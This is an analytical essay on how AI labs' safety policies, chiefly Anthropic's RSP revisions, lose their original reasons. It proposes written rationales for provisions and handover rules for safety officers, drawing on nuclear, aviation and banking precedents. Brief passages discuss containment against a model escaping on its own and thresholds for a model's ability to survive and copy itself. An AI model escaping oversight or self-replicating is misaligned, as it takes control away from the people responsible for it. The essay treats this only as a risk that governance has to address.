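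*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post on the October 2024 revision, describes how the policy lost one purpose of its security rules. The "containment measures" in the first version were meant to deal with both theft of a model and a model escaping on its own. According to the post, the "security standard" in the new version covered only theft. The post acknowledges that the older rules did little about escape at ASL-3 either, and Anthropic had judged that models at that level were unlikely to get past even simple security. Protection against escape would have mattered more at higher levels, which Anthropic had not yet defined. Someone drafting those levels from the new text alone could easily have left it out.

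### Was ASL-3 meant to stop Anthropic's own engineers?

Karnofsky reports that Anthropic staff disagreed about the aim of the ASL-3 security standard. Some believed it was meant to stop even a skilled engineer with authorized access to the model weights from stealing them, while others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considers the first goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had.

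Each side could have found support in the policy, depending on the version. In the first RSP, Anthropic aimed ASL-3 mainly at "non-state attackers", and a footnote defining the term listed hackers, terrorists and industrial spies but not employees. Its early ideas for ASL-4 said that theft should be prohibitively costly for states even if many employees helped them. A reader could conclude that dishonest staff were mostly a problem for ASL-4. But an appendix promised ASL-3 controls that required more than one person to act together, and tests of the defenses against insiders.

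The wording of version 2.1 favored the stricter reading, though its promise to mitigate "most" insider risk left some doubt. Six weeks later, version 2.2 adopted the narrower aim, a change Anthropic called "a minor revision". Staff who had always assumed the lower bar would have seen this as a clarification, and those who had worked toward the higher one as a retreat.

The disagreement affected which security measures looked worthwhile. Much of the work on ASL-3 security went into limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to copy something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower bar without these limits, though he still considers them a reasonable investment. A manager who believed in the lower bar could fairly ask why the company needed them, and might have found nobody able to answer if everyone who believed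 in the higher bar had left.

Turnover did not cause this confusion. McCandlish and Kaplan, the two officers who had been responsible for the policy, were still at the company, and whoever held the post had the power to settle ambiguities. Karnofsky does not say when staff held each view, so some may have remembered an older version of the policy.

### Was a pause the purpose of these policies?

The second dispute is about why RSPs existed. Karnofsky lists three goals from 2023: to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He labels a substantial voluntary pause "not a core goal", though many readers had understood the early policies as promises to pause.

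Karnofsky says that the first post on the subject, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), captures the original aims well. The post partly supports his account. METR, then called ARC Evals, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presented RSPs as a first step toward regulation. It also suggested the clause that would let a developer continue if others rushed ahead. But pausing was central to how the policies would work. METR listed five components of a good RSP, one of which was being prepared to pause if protections could not keep up. For the most extreme capabilities, it suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause. METR wanted the policies to appeal to people who favored a moratorium, because the policies would halt development if tests found real danger.

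Anthropic had gone further a week before METR's post. In the first RSP it wrote, in bold type, that "we commit to pause the scaling" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and the only exception it stated was an extreme emergency. A footnote said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

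Karnofsky's account therefore fits METR's text better than it fits Anthropic's. Williams and Freund write that the old RSP presented some recommendations for the whole industry as unilateral commitments, which is close to Karnofsky's view. But if the drafters meant them as recommendations, they chose very misleading words, and the statement to the British government repeated the mistake.

The promise to pause is compatible with the goal of pushing companies to build safeguards, because a company may threaten to stop its own training in the expectation that the threat will produce the safeguards in time. Anthropic made this argument when it wrote that the system gives it an incentive to solve safety problems so that it can resume scaling. On this reading, the promise could be useful even if nobody wanted a pause. But the threat is weaker if staff know that the people who made it would rather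 not carry it out, so the drafters had some reason not to write down all of their thinking. Karnofsky would probably disagree, since he thinks most of the pressure comes from the embarrassment of missing a public goal.

### Why the author's memory is not enough

Karnofsky was one of several people behind the idea. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. It also says its staff had varying opinions about pauses. Karnofsky presents the three goals as his own thinking, and he did not work at Anthropic when it adopted its policy.

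Evan Hubinger, who did take part in Anthropic's drafting, described the purpose differently at the time. In his *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), companies would first commit to stop scaling when a model reached certain capabilities and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then base binding rules on these policies. Hubinger argued that anyone who wanted a pause should put the conditions for ending it into an RSP, and he thought even a full stop would be easiest to achieve through RSPs with thresholds that were almost impossible to meet. He saw pausing as much of the purpose of RSPs, though he relied on governments to enforce it.

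The disagreement came up again in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and he quoted an old exchange with Hubinger. Hubinger replied that the policy's requirements were clear and that he had been explaining those, not whether Anthropic might amend them. The critic thought a promise a company can change at any time is not a commitment. He gave the analogy of a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

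Hubinger's distinction is accurate, since the first RSP had an amendment procedure. But an outsider who asked whether Anthropic would pause wanted to know what the company would do, and could not learn that from the text alone. The dispute is hard to settle from the comments because there is no record of the conversations, and the critic's count relies on his memory.

The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent. In another 2023 post, *We're not ready*, Karnofsky described a pause much larger than any one company could promise. It would cover general improvements in AI as well as the hardware for training, and he thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps. So he was not opposed to pauses, but he had never expected company policies to produce one.

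Even an author with a consistent record can reveal a purpose that nobody could have found in the text. Karnofsky writes that he supported very ambitious safeguards partly because he assumed companies would know what was achievable and push back on the rest. He regarded the first policies as drafts that companies would revise. The RSP provided for updates, but Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental ones and described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints", so staff who later treated the targets as fixed were following the text. Karnofsky's judgment has also changed. He now thinks that METR's 2023 post overestimated how clearly tests would show danger, and that he would have argued for a far less ambitious design if he had foreseen how people would treat revisions.

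Organizations also change the emphasis when they describe their past. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic listed its original hopes for the RSP: making safeguards a condition of launching and training models, encouraging competitors to follow, building consensus about risks, and working with governments on the hardest protections. These hopes are all compatible with the 2023 texts, but the announcement never uses the word "pause", which Anthropic had used for the policy's most notable feature when it wrote to the British government. Karnofsky says that people tell different stories about what changed because they understood the goals differently at the start, and he believes that both his account and the company's are honest. That seems likely, but honest accounts can still conflict, so texts from 2023 are better evidence of the original purpose than anyone's memory of it in 2026.

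Those texts also need checking for later edits. METR edited its post on October 26, 2023, after some readers worried that it seemed to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. METR marked the edit and linked to the original, so readers can still see the earlier wording.

### When forgetting helps

An organization can also remember too much. *Remembrance of Things Past?* (2004), Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips's study of a Canadian hotel company's joint ventures in Cuba, distinguishes accidental from deliberate forgetting. A company may lose valuable knowledge by neglecting it, but it may also need to abandon old habits before it can adopt better ones. When the people who defended a bad rule leave, the rule can be easier to abandon.

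Karnofsky similarly complains that people treated the first version of the RSP as a "sacred cow", so any loosening looked dishonorable whatever its merits. Requirements written when AI models were little more than chat programs might well be wrong for systems that act on their own. Kletz's procedures came from real accidents, whereas the drafters of the RSP had to guess at dangers that did not yet exist. A newcomer with no loyalty to those guesses may judge them more fairly than the people who made them.

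However, version 3.0 was a deliberate change by someone who knew the policy's history and argued openly against part of it. Critics could answer him because he gave reasons. When a reason is forgotten by accident, nobody realizes that there is anything to discuss. This is most dangerous for rules against rare disasters. A company that forgets why it needs a filter that blocks attacks every day will soon find out, but one that forgets why it limits access to model weights may see nothing go wrong for years and take that as proof that the limit was unnecessary.

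## How to record why each provision was adopted or changed

A company can prevent much of this forgetting by writing down its reasons when it adopts or changes a provision, while the people who argued over it can still correct the account. Later revisers need to know what danger the provision addresses, why its threshold is where it is, which alternatives the drafters rejected, what weaknesses they knew of, who disagreed and why, who is responsible for the provision now, and what should prompt the company to change it. Drafters tend to record only the danger. But someone who wants to cut a provision usually accepts that the danger is real and argues that a looser rule would deal with it just as well, and nobody can judge that argument without knowing how the drafters arrived at the stricter rule.

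### A record for an invented requirement

Suppose a developer limits how much data can leave the secure network that holds a model's weights, to make it hard for its own staff to steal them. Anthropic built controls of this kind for ASL-3, but the developer in this example and all the figures here are fictional.

| Entry | Text of the record |
|---|---|
| Provision | No more than 20 gigabytes a day may leave the network that holds the weights of our most capable models. |
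| Danger addressed | An employee with authorized access copies the weights out slowly enough to escape notice. |
| Reason for the threshold | The smallest useful copy of a protected model is 2,000 gigabytes, so a theft would take at least 100 days. Security staff need up to 14 days to review unusual traffic. We want a theft to take at least three times as long as a review, which is 42 days. |
| Alternatives rejected | A limit of 100 gigabytes, which would allow a theft in 20 days. No outgoing connection at all, which would stop researchers from sending test results to outside evaluators. |
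| Known weaknesses | Does not stop someone from carrying out a storage device. Assumes that part of a model is useless to a thief. The factor of three is a guess. |
| Dissent | The head of infrastructure expects the limit to delay evaluations and asked for 60 gigabytes. A security engineer thinks the effort would do more good if spent on routine patching. |
| Owner | Head of model security, or the deputy in their absence. |
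| When to reconsider | If the smallest useful copy falls below 840 gigabytes, if the review time changes, or if the limit delays an evaluation by more than a week. A period without thefts is no reason to relax it. |

Two years later, the drafters have left. A new manager proposes raising the limit to 100 gigabytes, because evaluations keep running late and nobody has tried to steal anything. She learns from the record that the drafters did not accept a quiet period as grounds for loosening the limit. With only the text of the rule, she would have had a good case. She also checks the size of the models and finds that engineers have produced a compressed version of only 600 gigabytes. At 20 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy it in 30 days, so the current limit already falls short of the drafters' standard. At 100 gigabytes, the theft would take six days, and the review could end more than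 a week after the thief finished.

The record also helps her get what she wants. The security team has since automated its review, which now takes two days. Three times that is six days, so a limit of 100 gigabytes just meets the original standard. She can propose that limit on condition that the review stays that fast, and record the condition. She may also decide that a factor of three is too low, since the drafters admitted it was a guess.

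Objections are probably the hardest part of the record to collect. Staff who have seen colleagues dismissed after talking to outsiders about safety may not want their names next to an objection. The company can leave the names out, because someone revising the provision later mainly needs the argument.

### What the developers publish now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish much less than this, though Anthropic has come closest. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions but not to give reasons, though it often gives them anyway. Its fullest explanations are for version 2.0. In one, it explained why a model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and it now thought that these abilities, at the level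 it had chosen, did not call for ASL-3. This explanation is useful to a successor because it shows that the old threshold was provisional.

Other entries give little explanation. The one for version 3.0 is two sentences long. For version 3.2, Anthropic listed the Trust's new powers without saying why it had granted them. For version 3.3, it wrote only that a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons would "better track the threat model of concern". No entry records any disagreement.

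Anthropic also publishes redlines, copies of the policy that mark every insertion and deletion. As of version 3.3, its updates page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 2.1 or the two large rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly all crossed-out text, so a table matching each old promise to its replacement would help readers more.

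Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, covering two thresholds, the dates the reports cover, redactions, and governance and review. Putting this section next to the risk assessment is a good idea because it lets readers see that the company changed a threshold before judging its models against it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new biological threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and he worries about other routes to a novel weapon. A list of rejected alternatives would show whether the drafters had considered those routes.

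Anthropic keeps its best records on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are its least binding promises. It archives each former goal with the original wording, the date it was set, the target date, and how confident Anthropic was of success. Anthropic (2026) also explains changes on the Roadmap page. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of its experimental security projects, it moved the deadline to September 30. It said it had shifted the resources to a broader security effort that it thought would do more good, and that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Someone who suspects that Anthropic was simply late can check this explanation against both dates and the progress of the broader effort.

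OpenAI published a list of changes with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and gave reasons for several of them. Adler noticed that the list didn't mention that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. Google DeepMind explained versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework in separate posts, but announced version 3.1 only in the old post on version 3.0, where few people would look for an explanation.

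### The missing ASL-4 commitment

In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy had no definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was approaching the next level, and that the policy still lacked these.

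According to the changelog at the back of Anthropic's policy, the promise ended with version 2.1, on March 31, 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic wrote there that it had decided not to maintain the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic announced the new commitment on its website under the same date without mentioning the one it replaced. Obsolete later corrected its article to say that a redline linked from the website did discuss the change.

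The word "quietly" in Obsolete's headline is therefore only partly right. Anthropic had disclosed the change and given a reason, but in a place few readers check, and its spokesperson first referred the reporter to a different revision. The changelog entry also omits the promise's purpose, which was presumably to stop the company from reaching one level of danger before it knew how to recognize the next. Reconsidering the thresholds does not ensure that the tests are ready in time. If Anthropic had been required to name the danger the old promise addressed, it would also have had to explain how it now planned to deal with it.

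In April 2026, Anthropic again left something out of the website, which listed only two of the three main changes in the policy's changelog for version 3.1. The missing change was probably the one ending the promise of separate internal reviewers. Both omissions may have happened by accident when Anthropic summarized the changes, and it could avoid this by publishing the same text in both places.

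### How other fields record their reasons

NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* advises engineers to attach a rationale to each requirement, because the reason is often not obvious and may be lost if nobody records it at the time. The rationale should also include any assumptions, such as that a new technology will work, so that engineers know to revisit the requirement if an assumption fails. Each requirement should also have an owner and a method of checking that the finished product complies. An AI developer could adopt this part of the guidance almost unchanged.

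American nuclear plants must keep records of their design basis, meaning the functions each safety system must perform and the limits within which it must work. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may change the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change passes a set of tests. Among other things, the change must not more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident the operator has already analyzed, or make a new type of accident possible. The operator must write down why the change passes, keep the evaluation for as long as it holds the license, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

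The Millstone plant in Connecticut had such records and ignored them. The safety analysis for the oldest of its three reactors assumed that during refueling, workers would let the fuel cool for 250 hours and then normally move about a third of it into a cooling pool. They routinely moved all of it, sometimes much sooner. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed the mismatch in 1992 and spent years trying to get the company and the NRC to act, as *TIME* reported in a 1996 cover story. All three reactors were out of service by that spring, and the oldest never restarted. The NRC later proposed a fine of $2.1 million and asked every nuclear operator in the country to explain how it knew that its plants matched their design records.

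The right analysis might have shown that the practice at Millstone was safe, but nobody had done that analysis before adopting the practice. A written reason protects a safety framework only if someone has to consult it before changing the rule or the practice. A developer could require anyone proposing an amendment to answer a short list of questions modeled on 10 CFR 50.59, such as whether the change makes a known danger more likely or removes the only safeguard against one.

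The Administrative Procedure Act also requires American government agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Courts judge the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by ones its lawyers think of later. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to comply mostly with belts that drivers could detach, and in 1981 the department's safety agency dropped the requirement because it doubted that such belts would help much. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court found the reversal unlawful, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

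In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing a policy must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The reasons must be more detailed if the change contradicts earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy. By this standard, Anthropic explained the end of the pause commitment fairly well in its announcement and in Karnofsky's long post, but explained the wider escape clause in version 2.0 badly, since the changelog does not mention it.

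The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) has a rule for how to use such records. Interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They use preparatory works, the records of the negotiations, to confirm that meaning, or to determine it if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Under this rule, the old RSP's plain promise to pause would count for more than anyone's memory of what the drafters hoped for. The escape clause would also get full weight, because it was part of the text even though it was in a footnote.

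### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the act doesn't define "material", and a single paragraph might count as a justification for a dozen changes. xAI's removal of its numerical limits on June 30, 2026 looks material, so anyone checking compliance could look for a justification published by July 30.

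The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about the content. For every update, signatories must include a changelog that describes how and why they changed the framework, with a version number and a date. They must give the framework to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators may therefore see reasons that the public does not. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so its duties when a framework changes should be much the same.

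These duties may not apply to the document outsiders care about most, since Anthropic and OpenAI cover their legal obligations in separate documents. A company could weaken its better-known policy, leave the legal document unchanged, and argue that it does not have to explain why.

### What a good record costs

Detailed records create legal risk. A note that an engineer objected to a limit, or that the drafters guessed a number, would help someone suing the company after an accident. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Lawyers may therefore prefer short, vague reasons. But a company that cannot explain why it removed a safeguard may look worse in court than one that made a reasonable decision and wrote down the objections. Sending every record through the legal department would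 not remove this risk, since legal privilege generally protects legal advice and not engineering decisions. A workable compromise is to keep a full internal record and publish a summary that states, for each provision, whether anyone objected.

Another problem is that people write reasons to please whoever will read them. In the changelog, Anthropic called its version 3.1 changes mostly clarifying, while admitting that the new research threshold involved "some substantive changes". On the website, it called both listed changes minor. Outsiders can challenge a reason only if it is specific enough to be wrong. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic's judgment about automated research rested partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the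 survey's sample size and question framing. METR could not have made that criticism if Anthropic had written only that experts judged the risk acceptable.

A good record can also give the drafters too much authority after they have left. If they were wrong, a page of careful reasoning can make a bad rule harder to remove than an unexplained one. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy for any reason. He also gives an example of how long uncertainty can last. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An instruction to "reconsider if the evidence changes" gives successors little help in a case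 like that, so drafters should also write down what the company will do if the evidence stays ambiguous and set a date for reviewing the rule.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, even if keeping the old rule has real drawbacks. His proposal can be combined with Karnofsky's. A company could let staff change most provisions for any good reason they are willing to write down. When one of its models is already close to the threshold, it could require a fuller explanation that also answers each of the original reasons. The February 2026 revision would have needed this fuller explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the research threshold that version 3.0 removed.

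## How to plan for the loss of a key safety officer

A record of reasons is only useful if someone at the company has the authority to act on it. When a single person has that authority, the company has what management writers call key-person dependence, meaning that one absence would stop a function or change how it works. A company can look for this before anyone resigns:

1. List every decision the framework requires, including minor ones such as interpreting an unclear clause.
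2. Write down who may make each decision, by title and by name.
3. Name someone who could make it tomorrow, with the authority, the knowledge and access to the evidence.
4. Describe what would stop if nobody could, and how long it would take anyone to notice.

The table applies these steps to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, using version 3.4 of the RSP. It leaves out step 3 because outsiders can't know whom Anthropic has prepared.

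| Officer's duty | Who else may do it under the policy | If the post were empty tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Approve Risk Reports and decisions on models | Nobody, though the chief executive must approve too | Approvals stop, or the chief executive decides alone |
| Propose changes to the policy | Nobody, though the chief executive must propose them too | The old text stays in force |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Nobody named | Contracts may go through unreviewed |
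| Oversee implementation and resources | Nobody named | Work continues, but nobody argues for more staff |
| Interpret the policy | Nobody named | Teams decide for themselves |
| Receive reports of breaches | At least one executive who does not report to the officer | Reporting continues |
| Declare that a public Risk Report is heavily redacted | The chief executive, the board or the Trust | One person fewer can trigger an outside review |

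The first two gaps are the easiest to notice, because a missing signature would hold up a report or an amendment. The gaps in the middle three rows are more worrying because the work would appear to go on as usual. For example, a sales team could sign a contract that conflicts with the policy, and the company might not notice until the yearly outside check on procedure.

A list of formal decisions will miss informal influence, such as Ilya Sutskever's reported ability to secure computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team. An organization can look for this kind of dependence on an officer by having the officer take two weeks off without answering messages. American bank supervisors have long advised banks to require this of staff in sensitive posts, mainly because some frauds are discovered when the person hiding them is away. A safety officer's absence could show which decisions stall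 and which colleagues make without asking.

Sam McCandlish, the first person to hold the post at Anthropic, is an obvious stand-in, but he would have to learn the Risk Reports, which did not exist when he held it.

### Four designs for the role

| Design | What the company loses when one person leaves | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer with no other job | The whole function, unless there is a deputy | Depends on the chief executive for the job and the budget |
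| An executive who also leads research | The whole function and its influence over research | Judges models that he or she helped build |
| A committee | One opinion and some knowledge | Members may come from departments that want to launch |
| A separate owner for each risk | Expertise in one risk | Owners may report to a manager with launch deadlines |

A full-time safety officer is the easiest to hold responsible, and a vacancy in the role is easy to see, but the officer has lower status. Anthropic's officers have been cofounders with technical jobs, who have higher status but also a stake in the models they judge.

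People raised this conflict when Anthropic (2024) announced version 2.0 of the RSP and the handover to Jared Kaplan. A forum commenter objected that the policy now rested on the personal judgment of Kaplan and Dario Amodei, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy. Another replied that the new rule gave the two an extra veto, since they could only accept or reject the case staff had made for a model's safety. The first commenter conceded this but still thought the policy had become too subjective. The objection is stronger under version 3, because the officer and the chief executive now also decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

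A committee can keep working after a member leaves, but each member may assume that somebody else is following a problem, and outsiders may not notice when the most skeptical member leaves. Putting a different person in charge of each risk, as OpenAI does for its three tracked risks, limits the damage from one departure to one subject. But there may then be nobody to judge a danger that doesn't fit any one subject, and the person they all report to becomes the new key person.

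The best design is probably a full-time safety officer whom the chief executive cannot remove without the board's consent, supported by a deputy and advised by a committee. This costs more than adding the duties to an existing executive's job, and the officer would still need the board's visible support to make up for having lower status than that executive.

### Silicon Valley Bank without a chief risk officer

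Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. For about eight months of 2022, it had no chief risk officer, the executive who checks whether a bank is taking too much risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (2023), the chief executive indicated in February 2022 that he intended to replace the officer, Laura Izurieta. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that she stepped down on April 29 and moved to a non-executive role that included helping to find her successor. She left the bank in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

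In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers ran risk management. Many of them were new, and in August supervisors described them as "still completing baseline assessments". The bank made some poor decisions in these months. In July it removed the last of its hedges against rising interest rates. At the end of August its own stress test showed it would be about $18 billion short of cash after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October it changed the test's assumptions, which cut the modeled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash.

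A chief risk officer might have challenged both decisions. The Federal Reserve wrote that a vacancy in the post "removes one layer of important internal oversight", but did not say that it caused the failure. The bank had started removing hedges in March, when Izurieta was still in the post, and had breached its long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, as the Federal Reserve's executive summary notes. Supervisors and the bank had also concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. Weak risk management may therefore explain both her exit and the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve inspector general's separate *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blamed several factors, including rapid growth, a concentrated customer base and poor controls. The case is good evidence that a vacancy can leave no senior person to challenge risky decisions,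 but weak evidence that filling the post would have saved the bank.

The board had neglected the post even before it fell vacant. In a May 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the directors that their risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to judge her performance. The bank's management risk committees were only advisory and did not need charters. A board that hears about its risk officer mainly from the chief executive cannot easily tell whether he is replacing her because she performs poorly or because she objects too much.

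Federal rules already required a bank of this size to have an experienced chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited it for a violation but chose not to, because the bank was looking for a replacement. A rule requiring the post does little if nobody enforces it during a long search.

### Handover and notification rules in other sectors

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. Under the handover rule in the FCA's *Handover procedures and material* (2024), when someone becomes a senior manager or their responsibilities change, the firm must take all reasonable steps to ensure that, by the time they start, they have "all information and material" they could reasonably expect to need to do the job effectively. The firm must do the same for whoever supervises them. It must also have a policy on how it complies and keep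 records of what it did. The rule covers banks, most larger insurers and the biggest firms of other kinds, but it sets no minimum overlap between the old manager and the new one.

Many firms prepare for the possibility that a manager falls ill or dies. The trade body TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019) says the most common approach is for each manager to keep a "living will", a frequently updated record of how they have handled current issues. Deloitte (2020) advises ranking the issues in handover notes and including opinions as well as facts, and reports that managers typically update the notes every quarter. An AI company could adopt living wills quickly, and they would help most after a dismissal, when the officer may have no chance to explain anything.

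British regulators also limit how long a firm can fill a post temporarily. Firms used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. Since April 24, 2026, they have had 12 weeks to submit the application, and the candidate may do the job until the regulators decide, according to the law firm HFW (2026). The change makes an unplanned gap less likely, but an interim manager may now serve longer before anyone outside the firm has judged them suitable.

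Under US aviation rules (14 CFR 119.65), an airline must normally have a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. It must list their names in its manual and tell its local FAA office within 10 days of any change or vacancy in these posts.

The closest nuclear equivalent to a Responsible Scaling Officer is probably the radiation safety officer at a hospital that uses radioactive material. Under 10 CFR Part 35, the hospital must give this person enough authority to stop unsafe operations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must normally amend the hospital's license before the hospital changes officers. A qualified substitute may fill in for up to 60 days a year, and the hospital must notify the commission within 30 days if it uses one or if the officer permanently stops work. At nuclear power plants, the standard operating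 conditions require the plant manager to name in writing who takes over when the manager is absent.

These notices go to a regulator that can inspect the company and act on what it learns. If an AI company told only the public, outsiders could ask questions but could not force it to answer.

### What AI law and company frameworks require

The European Union's Code of Practice covers responsibility for risk in the most detail. It calls for signatories to divide responsibility among people who oversee risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance that the process works. A company can meet this requirement by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code. A chief science officer would not qualify for the monitoring role under this approach, but Anthropic may have given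 that role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The code asks companies to describe how they allocate responsibility and to send the EU's AI Office any framework update within five business days of confirming it. It does not require companies to have a deputy or to give notice when someone new takes over an existing role. California's law is vaguer, since it only requires a company's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows that framework.

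The companies' own rules leave similar gaps. Anthropic names no deputy for the officer and sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. OpenAI left the post of head of Preparedness unfilled for at least six months without breaching its framework. Neither company has promised to tell the public when someone new takes over. Both could fix this without any new law by adding a few sentences to their frameworks stating who acts in the officer's absence, for how long, and when the company must announce a change.

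### Steps of a handover

The deadlines below are suggestions, partly borrowed from the rules above. No AI company has tested them.

1. Appoint a deputy before anyone plans to leave. The framework should give the deputy all of the officer's powers during an absence, including the power to refuse approval. If a deputy serves for more than 60 days, the board should have to confirm the appointment or name someone else, so the company can't put off choosing a permanent successor indefinitely.
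2. Arrange an overlap. The successor should watch the outgoing officer work through at least one Risk Report or major release, since that shows how they apply a vague standard to ambiguous evidence. At Anthropic this could take several months. After a sudden exit, the deputy has to take the outgoing officer's place.
3. Hand over a written list of open issues. It should cover disputed test results, requests for staff or computing power that executives refused, exemptions, informal interpretations that teams rely on, and models close to a threshold. The record of each provision explains why the rule exists, while this list explains where it is under strain. The officer should update it every quarter.
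4. Have independent directors interview the departing officer without the chief executive. They should ask what the officer refused to sign, who overruled them, and which provision they expect the company to weaken next. At Anthropic, the trustees could take part. The directors should write down the answers and ask again six months later, when the person may depend less on the company's goodwill.
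5. Tell the public within 10 days. The notice should name the outgoing officer, the interim or permanent successor, and the date on which the powers changed hands. It need not give reasons, which may be private.
6. Wait before the successor proposes looser rules. A delay of 90 days, or until the successor has completed one Risk Report, would give them time to learn what the provisions are for. Stricter rules and corrections of errors should be exempt.

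The last step, the delay, is the most debatable because a newcomer may be the first to recognize a bad rule. It also would not have stopped version 3.0 of the RSP, since its lead drafter, Holden Karnofsky, was not the officer. The delay would matter more for small revisions such as version 3.1, which a company can draft in weeks.

A company could also evade the delay by loosening the policy in the outgoing officer's last weeks, when that person has little reason to oppose the change. The delay should therefore begin when the officer gives notice or the company decides to replace them. If an emergency requires a looser rule before the delay ends, the board could approve an exception with an expiry date, and the new officer could then argue for making it permanent.
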